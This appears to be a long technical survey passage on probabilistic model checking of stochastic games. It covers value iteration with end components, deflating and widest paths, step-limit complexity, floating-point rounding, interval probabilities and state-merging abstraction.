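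The upper sequence can fail to converge to the lower one. Suppose s0 again has the third action, wait, which stays in s0 for one step. Waiting at every step avoids u, so the guaranteed probability of avoiding u from s0 is 1 for every k, and the upper bound stays at 1. The lower bound still stops at 0.7, because waiting does not bring play any closer to g.

The cause is an end component, a set of states in which play can circulate forever if the players choose suitable actions. Formally, each state in the set has at least one action that never leaves it, and play can get from any state in the set to any other using only such actions. With wait available, s0 forms an end component by itself, and every number from 0.7 to 1 satisfies the recursion's equations as the value of s0. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) explains that the eventual-reachability value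 is the least solution of its equations, while the lasting-safety value is the greatest solution of its equations. A sequence for eventual reachability that starts from above therefore converges to the wrong solution.

For MDPs, researchers had already solved the problem by merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that leave it. In one example from Eisentraut and colleagues, the upper bound stays at 1 unless two states are merged. The merged state has bounds of 1/3 and 2/3 after one round, 4/9 and 5/9 after two, and 13/27 and 14/27 after three, converging to 1/2.

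Merging fails in games because the states of an end component can have different values. Suppose the adversary owns a state p from which it can move to q or r, both owned by the controller. From q the controller can return to p or leave with a 0.4 chance of success, and from r it can return to p or leave with a 0.6 chance. The adversary moves to q, so p and q have value 0.4 and r has value 0.6. Merging all three into one controller state would give that state a value of 0.6, which the controller cannot guarantee from p. Merging only p and q would be correct here, but in general the program has only approximate exit values, and these may never be precise enough to determine which is smaller.

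### Deflating

The method of Eisentraut and colleagues lowers the upper bounds without changing the game. A controller that stays in an end component forever never reaches the target, so it must leave, and it can do no better than its best exit. The program finds sets of states that appear, on current estimates, to be end components whose states all have the same value. It then reduces, or deflates, the upper bounds in each set to the upper bound of the controller's best exit, or to 0 if the controller has no exit. It ignores the adversary's exits because the adversary need not use them. In the example with wait, the best exit from s0 is careful, whose upper bound is 0.7, so deflating reduces the bound at s0 from 1 to 0.7.

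Eisentraut and colleagues proved that the two sequences then always converge to the value, which gave value iteration on these games its first practical stopping criterion. They tested the method with a precision of 10⁻⁶ and a time limit of 15 minutes. On the microgrid model it took 14 seconds, compared with 10 for PRISM-games, which gives no error bound. On a cloud-computing model with 34,954 states and 17,477 sets to deflate, it took 123 seconds, compared with 9 for PRISM-games, even when it searched for sets to deflate only once every ten rounds. When it searched in every round, it ran out of time. A variant that explores the game by simulation took 12 seconds on this model because it needed to visit only 768 states, but it failed on a team-formation model where most states mattered.

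Close bounds alone do not give the controller a good strategy, because waiting forever can look as good as playing carefully. Eisentraut and colleagues therefore search backward from the target and, among the actions that look best, choose one with some chance of bringing play closer to it. The adversary can just take the action with the smallest upper bound, because play that circles forever never reaches the target.

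### Using the probability of being undecided

Deflating repairs end components but does not speed up cycles that play leaves with small probability. Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025), in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, address these by separating two quantities that depend on the step limit. Let reachₖ(s) be the probability that play from s has reached the target within k steps, and stayₖ(s) the probability that it is still undecided, meaning neither in the target nor in a hopeless state. If every undecided state has a value between l and u, then

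reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · l ≤ V(s) ≤ reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · u.

For a process without choices, reachₖ and stayₖ also give good values of l and u. At best, play that is undecided after k steps is back in the most favourable state, and this repeats every k steps. The resulting geometric series adds up to reachₖ/(1 − stayₖ) for that state. So u is the largest value of this ratio over all undecided states, and l is the smallest. This requires stayₖ to be below 1 in every undecided state.

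In the coin-tossing chain, no state is hopeless, so reachₖ and stayₖ always add up to 1. After 20 steps every state has some chance of success, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the method correctly returns 1. Ordinary bounded value iteration would need about 29 million steps for a precision of 10⁻⁶. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a single state that reaches the target with probability 0.01, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise repeats. Bounded value iteration takes 682 rounds and sound value iteration takes one. In a small game with both players, bounded value iteration takes 685 rounds and sound value iteration takes two.

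With players, the ratios alone can give wrong bounds, because a change in l or u can change which action is best. The algorithm therefore limits how far each update may move the bounds. End components are also a problem, because a controller that can remain in one has stayₖ = 1. Azeem and colleagues make the controller take the best exit from each end component, remove the states with those exits, and repeat the search in what remains. This procedure can still cycle. In one of their examples, the best exit alternates between two states, and each change undoes the progress made at the other state. A "delay" action prevents this by keeping a state's numbers unchanged whenever an update would raise its upper bound. The method performs about as well as bounded value iteration overall, and clearly better on systems with such slow cycles.

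### Widest paths

*Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo, 2025) presents a way to update upper bounds without searching for end components. Each action has a width, the average of the current upper bounds over its possible next states. The width of a path to the target is the smallest width of any action on it, and a path that never reaches the target has width 0. To update the upper bounds, the program solves a game in which the controller seeks a wide path and the adversary a narrow one. The controller also chooses the outcomes of random moves, which can only raise the upper bounds, so they remain valid.

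In the example with wait, when the upper bounds are 0 at u and 1 everywhere else, fast has width 0.6, strike has width 0.7, and careful, wait and stall have width 1. The adversary strikes at c, so the widest path from c has width 0.7. The widest path from s0 goes through c and also has width 0.7. Waiting first cannot widen it, because the path still has to reach g. One update therefore lowers the bound at s0 from 1 to 0.7.

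Phalakarn and colleagues compared six algorithms with a precision of 10⁻⁶ and a time limit of ten minutes. The next table gives running times in seconds for four of them. PET2 is a tool based on deflating that explores only part of the game and includes many engineering improvements.

| Model | Deflating | PET2 | Sound value iteration | Widest-path games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud, size 7 | over 600 | over 600 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
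| artificial game with many end components, size 10,000 | over 600 | 108.6 | over 600 | 30.6 |
| microgrid, size 5 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 139.3 | 61.0 |
| two investors, size 40 | 166.6 | 86.4 | 346.5 | 271.3 |
| robot and human in a 10 × 10 hallway | 11.7 | 10.2 | 11.9 | over 600 |

No method is best on every model. The widest-path method does best when there are many end components, but it fails on a hallway model that the others solve in about ten seconds. All four methods give an error bound when they finish, so a designer can try several and use the first result. Phalakarn and Hasuo have since extended two-sided iteration to parity objectives, whose values are in general neither the least nor the greatest solution of the equations.

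### Repeated missions

A bounded safety result covers one mission, but most systems carry out many. Suppose that from every state in a set C, the controller can keep the risk of entering an unsafe state during one mission to at most p against every adversary. Suppose also that every mission starts in C. Whatever has happened in earlier missions, the next one is then safe with probability at least 1 − p. Multiplying these factors shows that m missions are all safe with probability at least (1 − p)ᵐ, so the total risk is at most

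1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

The bound holds even if the missions are not independent and the adversary learns from earlier ones, because p bounds the risk of each mission for every adversary strategy and every starting state in C. With p = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An adversary that can cause a risk of exactly p in every mission attains it. To keep the total risk over 1,000 missions below 1 per cent, p must be about 0.00001.

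The set C has to include every state in which a mission can start, and p has to be the largest risk among those states. In the running example, the risk within one step from s0 is 0, because the controller can play careful, but a long series of one-step missions still carries risk. The first mission ends in c, where the adversary can strike, and the risk within one step from c is 0.3. Similarly, if a robot can finish one mission with a low battery or an intruder nearby, C has to include those states.

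The corresponding result for reachability is more favourable. If the controller can reach the target within k steps with probability at least q > 0 from every state outside the target, it can do so within mk steps with probability at least 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, and eventually with probability 1. The coin-tossing chain satisfies this condition with k = 20 and q = 2⁻²⁰, but the running example fails it because of u.

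### Practical rules for choosing k

When the requirement includes a deadline, k should be derived from it. If the time per move is uncertain, k should be the possible value that is worst for the controller. For example, if each move takes between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, between 80 and 100 moves fit within a 40-second deadline, so k should be 80 for reachability and 100 for safety.

Backward induction up to k also produces the value for every smaller limit, so plotting the whole curve takes no extra computation. The curve shows how much a looser deadline would raise the guaranteed value. In the example, the value rises by 0.036 between three and five steps, and not at all after seven. However, a flat stretch does not show that the value has stopped rising, since the curve for the coin-tossing chain stays at 0 for the first 19 steps before rising.

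If the step limit k is meant to approximate unbounded play, the designer should also compute the upper sequence, raise k until the gap is small enough, and report both bounds. If the gap stops shrinking, the cause is usually an end component, which can be handled with deflating or widest paths. If the gap shrinks very slowly, sound value iteration may help. The horizon derived from the expected conditional distance is useful mainly when a physical constraint, such as a limited number of retries, prevents successful play from taking long.

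For a safety requirement that covers a system's whole life, k can be the length of one mission if every mission starts in a state that the bound covers. The designer can then derive the permitted risk per mission from the permitted total. If the system has no natural breaks at which it returns to one of these states, the designer needs either a step limit as long as the system's life or the value without a limit.

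A k-step strategy ignores everything after step k, so its last moves can be reckless if the system keeps running. Some designers avoid this by recomputing the plan before every move with the full k steps ahead, but a controller that replans this way needs its own analysis. In the example with k = 7, it always plans as if seven steps were left, so it behaves exactly like "always careful" and guarantees a probability of only 0.271 within seven steps instead of 0.7.

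## Running time, memory and rounding error

Each round of backward induction multiplies every transition's probability by one stored value. A game with m transitions therefore needs about k·m multiplications for a step limit of k. Chen and colleagues analysed a model of a network of five sensors that have to reach a joint decision. It has 100,032 states and 760,430 transitions, so k = 1,000 requires about 760 million multiplications, which takes a modern processor a few seconds.

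The memory needed depends on what the program has to return. The sizes below are for the sensor model with k = 1,000, using 8 bytes per value, 12 per transition and 1 per action.

| Stored data | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| the transitions | every query | 9.1 MB |
| two lists of values | the probability alone | 1.6 MB |
| 1,000 tables of actions | one player's and the other's strategy | 100 MB |
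| all 1,001 lists of values | a full record of the computation | 801 MB |

A program can save memory by storing only some of the lists of values, say every 32nd, and recomputing the others when needed. During play, the number of steps left counts down from 1,000. At the start of each block of 32 steps, the controller recomputes that block's actions from the nearest stored list for fewer remaining steps. The stored lists take about 26 MB and the current block of actions about 3 MB, but the total computation roughly doubles.

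### Step limits in binary

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so whether backward induction runs in polynomial time depends on how the step limit k is written. Its k·m operations are polynomial in the input length if k is written in unary, where a limit of one million takes a million marks. In binary, the same limit takes 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the number of rounds, so backward induction takes exponential time.

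Balaji and colleagues proved that no method avoids this in general. When k is written in binary, deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move for reaching a target within k steps is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. The result holds even for MDPs, which have a single decision-maker. It extends to games because MDPs are a special case of games and backward induction solves both in exponential time.

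The proof uses the recursion as a computer. Consider two states x and y. From x, action a leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each, and action b leads to y. From y, the only action leads to x. Let Xⱼ and Yⱼ be the best probabilities of being in y after exactly j steps, starting from x and y, each multiplied by 2ʲ. Then

Xⱼ = max(Xⱼ₋₁ + Yⱼ₋₁, 2Yⱼ₋₁) and Yⱼ = 2Xⱼ₋₁.

Starting from (0, 1), the pairs are (2, 0), (2, 4), (8, 4) and so on. Each round of the recursion adds whole numbers and takes a maximum.

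Balaji and colleagues showed that these two operations are enough to run any program for exponentially many steps. Large whole numbers encode the program's memory. A conditional instruction such as "add x if the test succeeds" becomes "add max(0, x + t)", where t is 0 if the test succeeds and at most −x if it fails. The recursion cannot subtract, so the construction adds a common offset to all the numbers and raises that offset instead of subtracting. A final step replaces "after exactly k steps" with "within k steps". The optimal first action then depends on whether the program halts in time.

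The program needs only two lists of values at a time, but the values themselves can become very long. A value can halve at every step, so after k steps it may need about k bits, which is exponential in the number of digits of k. There are compact ways to compute with such long numbers, but no known efficient way to take their maximum in that form.

The other is that optimal strategies might be simple. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and a computer can evaluate the chain's k-step behaviour in polynomial memory. If some optimal strategy always had a short description and produced a small enough chain, a program could try all short strategies in turn and keep the best. Balaji and colleagues' result rules this out unless PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory, equals EXPTIME.

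It is easier to decide whether a player can reach the target with certainty within k steps. The set of states from which this is possible never shrinks as the step limit grows. Each round of the computation allows one more step, and once a round adds no state, later rounds add none. In a game with n states, the set therefore stops growing after at most n rounds, however large k is. Deciding whether a player can be in the target with certainty after exactly k steps is much harder, because a state can repeatedly enter and leave the set of winning states as the number of steps grows. Balaji and colleagues list this problem as PSPACE-complete. They left open the exact complexity of deciding whether some strategy achieves a given expected reward within a step limit written in binary.

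Step limits can be very large in practice. If a move lasts one second, 30 years of operation take about 950 million rounds, and the computation for the sensor model would take more than eight days at a billion multiplications per second. A designer would usually do better to bound the risk of one mission or to compute the value without a step limit.

Writing the step limit in binary also makes some proposed strategies hard to check. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, consider players with separate reachability goals whose strategies are given as small automata. Deciding whether the strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stronger requirement, since no player can gain by deviating after any history, yet deciding whether the strategies meet it is in PSPACE.

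In the running example, the earlier controller for k = 9, which plays fast with three steps left and still secures 0.7, forms a Nash equilibrium with the adversary's optimal strategy, but not a subgame-perfect one. One history after which a player gains by changing a single move is enough to refute subgame perfection, and the strategies already determine the rest of play. Refuting a Nash equilibrium means showing that a player can do better from the start, which may require changing many moves, so the check involves a step-limited MDP.

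### Games without a deadline

In theory, a game without a deadline is easier than one with a step limit written in binary, because memoryless strategies are optimal. A memoryless strategy is short, and fixing one player's strategy leaves an MDP solvable in polynomial time. Deciding whether the value is at least q is therefore in NP ∩ co-NP, since an optimal controller strategy is a short proof that it is, and an optimal adversary strategy is a short proof when it is not.

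Chen and colleagues proved in 2013 that model checking an rPATL formula, which may mix queries with and without step limits, is in NP ∩ co-NP if all step limits are in unary and the formula does not use the reward operator F⁰. For arbitrary formulas the bound rises to NEXP ∩ co-NEXP, which allows exponentially long proofs. F⁰ gives a play no reward if it never reaches the target, so the best action can depend on the reward collected so far, up to an amount that may be exponentially large. If a formula has only probability queries with unary step limits, backward induction checks it in polynomial time, which is a better bound than the theorem gives.

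The theory of the unbounded problem changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results found by AI. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. One preprint, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), concerns games in which every move gives a reward and the controller wants a high long-run average. It reports a running time of 2^O((log L)²) for an input of L bits. This is quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ᴸ.

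A reachability game is a mean-payoff game in which the absorbing target gives a reward of 1 per move and all other states give 0, so the long-run average is 1 if play reaches the target and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's algorithm finds the states with a value of at least 0. If q is subtracted from every reward, these are the states from which the controller can reach the target with probability at least q. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, had already shown that a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of game would give one for the other.

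Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a quasipolynomial bound by a different method in the same month. They add a small discount to the recursion, so each round multiplies the distance between any two lists of values by at most 1 − γ. Plain iteration may need about 1/γ rounds, and γ can be exponentially small. Their algorithm instead keeps a cube, with one dimension per state, that contains the true values. In each round it moves one of the two faces in every dimension inward by an eighth of the cube's side. The number of rounds then grows only with the number of digits of precision.

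The difficult part is choosing a face that can move without excluding the true values. The algorithm does this by solving many problems with half as many dimensions and taking a majority vote of their answers. Each answer identifies a safe face only when the true value is very close to the opposite face. Unlike OpenAI's game algorithms, this one does not require the recursion to be monotone.

These algorithms do not yet help with practical games. With a hidden constant of 1, the bound 2^((log L)²) is already 2¹⁰⁰ for an input of 1,024 bits.

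Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm for mean-payoff games that is polynomial when the number of random states, r, is fixed. It takes N^O(2ʳ) operations on a game of size N, whatever the rewards and probabilities. The algorithm replaces one random state with a final state of unknown value and solves the smaller game symbolically. To compare two expressions containing the unknown, it solves the smaller game again with a trial value. Each additional random state therefore roughly squares the number of operations, which is why r appears in a double exponent. For reachability alone, they cite an earlier randomised algorithm with a better expected time, 2^O(r) times a polynomial.

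No polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem has appeared. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, November 2026) still describes whether one exists as a major open problem. Its results are for games with simultaneous moves and no deadline, where near-optimal strategies may need probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponentially many digits. The paper nevertheless proves that deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is in NP ∩ co-NP.

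### Models built from components

Engineers usually describe each component as a module with its own variables instead of listing states one by one, and the tool combines the modules into one game. Ten components with ten local states each can produce 10¹⁰ joint states. Chen and colleagues measured this growth, called state explosion, in 2013 with a step-limited query on the sensor model, using a 2.80 GHz computer with 32 GB of memory.

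| Sensors | States | Transitions | Seconds to build | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,240 | 6,240 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 11,645 | 73,948 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 100,032 | 760,430 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Each extra sensor multiplies the number of states by about nine. At that rate, ten sensors would produce about six billion states, and storing two lists of values would take about 95 GB. The timings are mainly of historical interest. The 2025 comparison by Phalakarn and colleagues is more recent but covers queries without a deadline, where the number of rounds depends on convergence rather than k.

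The 2013 version of PRISM-games stored every state separately. Kwiatkowska and colleagues later used decision diagrams, which work best when many states share the same value. Backward induction can give those states different values. In the coin-tossing chain, which needs 20 heads in a row, the 21 states have only two different values with no steps left but 21 with 20 steps left.

A tool can also build only the states that play can reach from the start. With a limit of k steps, it can stop exploring after k moves, and a state that play first reaches after d moves needs values for at most k − d remaining steps. If the tool runs out of memory earlier, it can bound the answer by giving unexplored states the value 0 for a lower bound and 1 for an upper bound. Simulated runs can guide the exploration towards the states that affect the answer most, as they did for the cloud-computing model.

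Sampling can also replace the exact averages in the recursion. The program draws N random outcomes for each action and repeats this from every outcome until the deadline at step k. With two actions per state, this takes about (2N)ᵏ simulated moves, however many states the game has. For N = 100, that is 8 million moves for k = 3 but 64 trillion for k = 6. The result is an estimate with some probability of a large error, so it cannot replace a guaranteed bound.

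### How rounding errors add up

A program can avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions. If the probabilities have common denominator D, each step can add log₂ D bits to a value. In the running example, all probabilities have one decimal place, so D = 10 and each step can add about 3.3 bits. After 1,000 steps, a value may take about 415 bytes, compared with 8 for an ordinary floating-point number. Longer numbers also make each round slower. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, notes that exact methods work only for relatively small models.

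Floating-point numbers have a fixed length, so most operations round their results. In backward induction these errors add up but do not multiply. Suppose that rounding changes any state's value by at most δ in one round. Let Wⱼ be the computed values, with W₀ = V₀. Then, for every state s,

|Wⱼ(s) − Vⱼ(s)| ≤ jδ.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that with j − 1 steps left, every computed value is within (j − 1)δ of the true one. The sum for an action averages these values with weights that add up to 1, so its error is also at most (j − 1)δ. If every number in a list changes by at most (j − 1)δ, so do its maximum and minimum, so choosing the best action does not increase the error, even if rounding leads to the wrong choice. Rounding at the current step adds at most δ, so the error with j steps left is at most jδ.

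In double precision, rounding to nearest causes a relative error of at most u = 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) per operation. If each action has at most b outcomes, δ is about (b + 1)u, including the error from storing the probabilities. In the running example b = 2, so δ is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The total error is then at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 20 steps and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after a million.

The recursion also preserves relative accuracy, which matters for a risk of 10⁻¹⁸ because an absolute error of 10⁻¹⁵ would be too large. It only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers and takes maxima and minima, so the relative error after k steps is at most about k(b + 1)u, provided that no number becomes too small for the format. The program should therefore compute a very small risk directly. If it computes the probability of safety instead, 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ rounds to 1 and the risk comes out as 0.

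Rounding errors that grow in proportion to time can still be serious when each step adds a larger error. Hartmanns recalls a Patriot missile battery that converted clock ticks to seconds using a rounded value of 1/10. After 100 hours of operation in 1991, it misjudged the position of an incoming missile by more than half a kilometre, and 28 people died.

### Rounding in a chosen direction

A tiny rounding error can reverse a yes-or-no answer. Hartmanns tested a small model in which the probability of reaching the target is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸ and the requirement is that it be at most 1/2. The correct answer is "false", but double precision rounds the probability to exactly 0.5. PRISM and two other model checkers, Storm and mcsta, wrongly returned "true" in some of their floating-point settings, even with some methods meant to guarantee the result's precision. PRISM and Storm returned the correct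 answer when they used exact fractions. The model has no cycles, so a step-limited query can fail in the same way.

The solution is directed rounding, which standard floating-point arithmetic supports by letting a program round every result down or every result up. A program that rounds all probabilities, products and sums down gets values no greater than the true ones. This follows by induction, because lowering a non-negative input to a sum, product, maximum or minimum never raises the output. Rounding everything up gives an upper bound for the same reason. In Hartmanns's example, the lower bound is at most 0.5 and the upper bound is slightly above 0.5, so the tool can report "unknown" instead of a wrong "true".

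Keeping both bounds doubles the memory for values. Interval iteration, which solves unbounded queries by working from below and above, already needs two lists of values, so directed rounding adds none. A step-limited query often needs only one bound. The program can round everything down to prove that the controller succeeds with probability at least q, or round everything up to prove that a risk is at most p. To convert a risk into a probability of safety, it should subtract the upper bound on the risk from 1 and round the result down.

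Hartmanns built directed rounding into mcsta, the first probabilistic model checker to compute correct lower and upper bounds on reachability with floating-point numbers. Speed depends on the hardware, because changing the rounding direction between operations can be slow. The newer AVX-512 processor instructions improve support for choosing the rounding direction.

A program can contain mistakes even if its method is sound. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) mention an omission in the published pseudocode of sound value iteration that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that an existing version of interval iteration for expected rewards in mcsta fails to converge on some inputs.

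Kohlen and colleagues therefore used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. They proved interval iteration correct, then refined its mathematical definition into low-level code with directed rounding, proving each refinement correct. The code runs inside mcsta at a speed competitive with unverified tools. It handles MDPs, so it can check a controller that the designer has already fixed, but it cannot search for the best controller in a game. If the query has a deadline, the step count is stored in the state.

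## Games with uncertain probabilities, merged states or continuous states

Backward induction needs a finite list of states and an exact probability for every transition, which a designer may not have. Probabilities estimated from data contain errors, a model built from components may have too many states to store, and a vehicle's position and speed vary continuously. The recursion still works if an extra player chooses whatever the model leaves unspecified. The result is a lower bound on the guaranteed value if this player opposes the controller, and an upper bound if it helps the controller.

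### Probabilities known to within an interval

Suppose tests of the running example show only that fast reaches g with probability between 0.55 and 0.65, and strike with probability between 0.65 and 0.75. Both actions otherwise lead to u, and careful and stall keep their exact probabilities. The extra player, which researchers call nature, picks a probability from that action's interval whenever a player takes fast or strike.

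A hostile nature always picks the lowest probability of reaching g, so with one step left, fast is worth 0.55. In c with two steps left, stalling gives the controller 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.595, which is less than the 0.65 from striking, so the adversary stalls. In s0 with three steps left, careful is worth 0.595 and fast 0.55, so the controller plays careful. A helpful nature raises the value of careful to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.685. The three-step value of 0.64 therefore becomes a range from 0.595 to 0.685.

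| Step limit k | Hostile nature | Exact probabilities | Helpful nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.64 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.636 | 0.676 | 0.717 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.745 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

If the true probabilities lie within their intervals, the true guaranteed value lies in this range. A controller that follows the strategy computed for the worst-case probabilities in the intervals is guaranteed at least the lower bound. A requirement of 0.59 within three steps is therefore already met. A requirement of 0.7 cannot be met, and further tests cannot change that unless they show that the intervals were wrong. For a requirement of 0.62, more tests might show whether it can be met.

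The recursion also shows which tests would help. The lower bound for three steps rises by 0.009 for every 0.01 added to the lower limit for fast, but the lower limit for strike could drop to 0.595 without changing that bound. From k = 7 onwards, the lower bound equals the lower limit for strike.

By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent trials are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and halving the margin takes four times as many trials. The guarantee holds only if every interval contains the true probability. For a model with 1,000 estimated probabilities, 99 per cent confidence that all the intervals are correct requires about 99.999 per cent confidence in each, unless the designer knows more about how the errors are related.

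### Finding the worst distribution

When an action has more than two possible next states, nature has to divide the probability among them. Each share must stay within its limits, and the shares must add up to 1. The worst division for the controller comes from a simple procedure:

1. Sort the next states by their value with j − 1 steps left, lowest first.
2. Give each state its lower limit.
3. Subtract the sum of the lower limits from 1 to find how much probability remains.
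4. Go down the list, raising each state to its upper limit, until nothing remains. The last state to be raised may stop short of its limit.

Suppose stalling could also damage the system, so it leads to s0 with probability 0.7 to 0.9, to g with 0.05 to 0.15 and to u with 0.05 to 0.15. With two steps left in c, the next states are worth 0 for u, 0.55 for s0 and 1 for g. The lower limits on the probabilities add up to 0.8, leaving 0.2 to assign. Assigning 0.1 to u brings it to its upper limit of 0.15, and the other 0.1 raises s0 to 0.8, while g stays at 0.05. The action is then worth 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.49 to the controller.

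No other division is worse for the controller. If a state is below its upper limit while a higher-value state is above its lower limit, moving probability from the higher-value state to the other lowers the average. For a helpful nature, the program sorts the states in the opposite order.

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use this procedure inside backward induction. If D(s, a) is the set of distributions that the intervals allow for action a in state s, their recursion takes the following form in a turn-based game for states that are neither target nor unsafe:

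- Vⱼ(s) = max over actions a of the min over P in D(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′) if the controller owns s;
- Vⱼ(s) = min over actions a of the min over P in D(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′) if the adversary owns s.

He and Parker's games allow simultaneous moves, so their program uses the inner minima as the entries of the matrix games described earlier.

To prove the method correct, He and Parker turn nature's choices into moves of the adversary. After the players act, the expanded game enters an intermediate state in which the adversary picks the distribution. An interval set contains infinitely many distributions, but an average over it is smallest at one of its finitely many corners. The adversary therefore needs only the corners, which makes the expanded game finite and determined. Nature's value is therefore the same whether nature commits to a distribution before or after the players choose.

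The program never builds the expanded game, because the sorting procedure finds the right corner directly. A modeller who builds the expanded game by hand has to adjust the step limit, because each original step becomes two transitions. He and Parker's step counter decreases only on the second transition.

### Why the bound is cautious

The recursion lets nature choose new probabilities for every state, action and step, but most real uncertainty doesn't vary that freely. Suppose a mission uses the same switch twice and succeeds only if the switch closes the first time and stays open the second. The switch closes with a fixed but unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, so the mission succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. If nature can choose p separately for each use, it picks 0.4 the first time and 0.6 the second, and the computed value is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16.

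Nature's choice of probabilities can also depend on how many steps remain. In the earlier game where the better choice alternates between y and z, suppose a state x leads to y with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and to z otherwise. A hostile nature favours y when an odd number of steps will remain after the move and z when an even number will. The wear on a real component, however, does not depend on how many steps remain in the query.

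The lower bound is still valid in both cases, because a nature that chooses afresh each time could also make the same choice every time. The bound may be lower than necessary, but researchers accept this because independence lets a program solve a small problem for each action separately. If one unknown parameter affects several states, its worst value at one state depends on its effects at the others, so the program can no longer treat each action separately. He and Parker note that computing values for such linked sets is often intractable even with a single decision-maker.

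In the running example, independence does not loosen the lower bound. The hostile nature picks 0.55 for fast and 0.65 for strike every time, so fixing the probabilities at those values gives the same bound.

If nature can change the probability of any set of next states by at most δ from its estimated value, the k-step value changes by at most kδ. The proof uses the same induction as for rounding errors. All values lie between 0 and 1, so each round adds at most δ to the change. With δ = 0.05 and k = 3, the bound is 0.15. The value in the example changes by only 0.045, because fast and strike both end play, so nature acts at most once.

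### Experiments with interval games

He and Parker added the method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing benchmark models, widening every probability other than 0 and 1 into an interval. One model has two robots on a grid, with intervals that extend 0.01 on either side of the original probabilities. They computed the probability with which one robot can guarantee reaching its goal within k steps without a crash.

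| Grid | k | States | Value, exact | Value, hostile nature | Seconds, exact | Seconds, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 226 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 3,970 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 12 × 12 | 12 | 20,450 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 3.90 | 7.21 |

The guaranteed value falls by about 0.01 per step. An uncertainty of one percentage point hardly matters for a single move, but over 12 steps it lowers the guarantee by about a fifth. A designer who reports 0.52 for the largest grid should therefore have good evidence for the model's probabilities.

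The largest model in these experiments is a network protocol with 2,237,981 states and 9.6 million transitions. Solving a query without a step limit took 4,670 seconds with exact probabilities and 4,261 seconds with intervals. The intervals made each round slower, but the values converged in fewer rounds. A query limited to k steps always takes k rounds, so intervals can't reduce the number of rounds.

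Uncertain probabilities are harder to handle when the players are self-interested. Suppose a player chooses between two actions whose probabilities of success are known only to lie within intervals. If the intervals overlap, neither action is the best reply for all possible values, so there may be no strategies that form a Nash equilibrium whatever the true values are. He and Parker's program found no such robust equilibrium for one query about the robots. For another query, on the 12 × 12 grid, it took 2,896 seconds to find one, compared with 8.6 seconds for an ordinary equilibrium.

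### Merging states into blocks

Merging similar states into blocks shrinks a large model, but the smaller model no longer records which state within a block the game is in. Someone therefore has to decide which of those states' actions and probabilities apply. If the decision-maker already in the model makes that choice, the computed probability can be far too high.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Stochastic Games for Verification of Probabilistic Timed Automata*, give an example with real-valued clocks, so the original model has infinitely many states. Acting immediately leads to the target with probability 0.6, and waiting one time unit first leads to it with probability 0.4. The true maximum is therefore 0.6, but the merged model gives 1. Its merged states do not record when the action happened, so each random outcome can be treated as if the action had happened at whichever time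 makes that outcome lead to the target.

In 2006, the same three researchers had proposed game-based abstraction, which gives the choice to a separate player. On entering a block, this player picks one of its original states. The decision-maker then picks an action available in that state, and chance picks the next block. If α is the new player's strategy and σ the decision-maker's, then

min over α of max over σ of P(E) ≤ true maximum ≤ max over α of max over σ of P(E).

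Kwiatkowska and colleagues used this for systems with one decision-maker and no step limit. Backward induction extends it to two players and a deadline. Every block must consist entirely of target states, entirely of unsafe states, or entirely of other states. For a block B of other states, the lower bound with j steps left is

Lⱼ(B) = min over s in B of the best Σ P(s, a, B′) · Lⱼ₋₁(B′),

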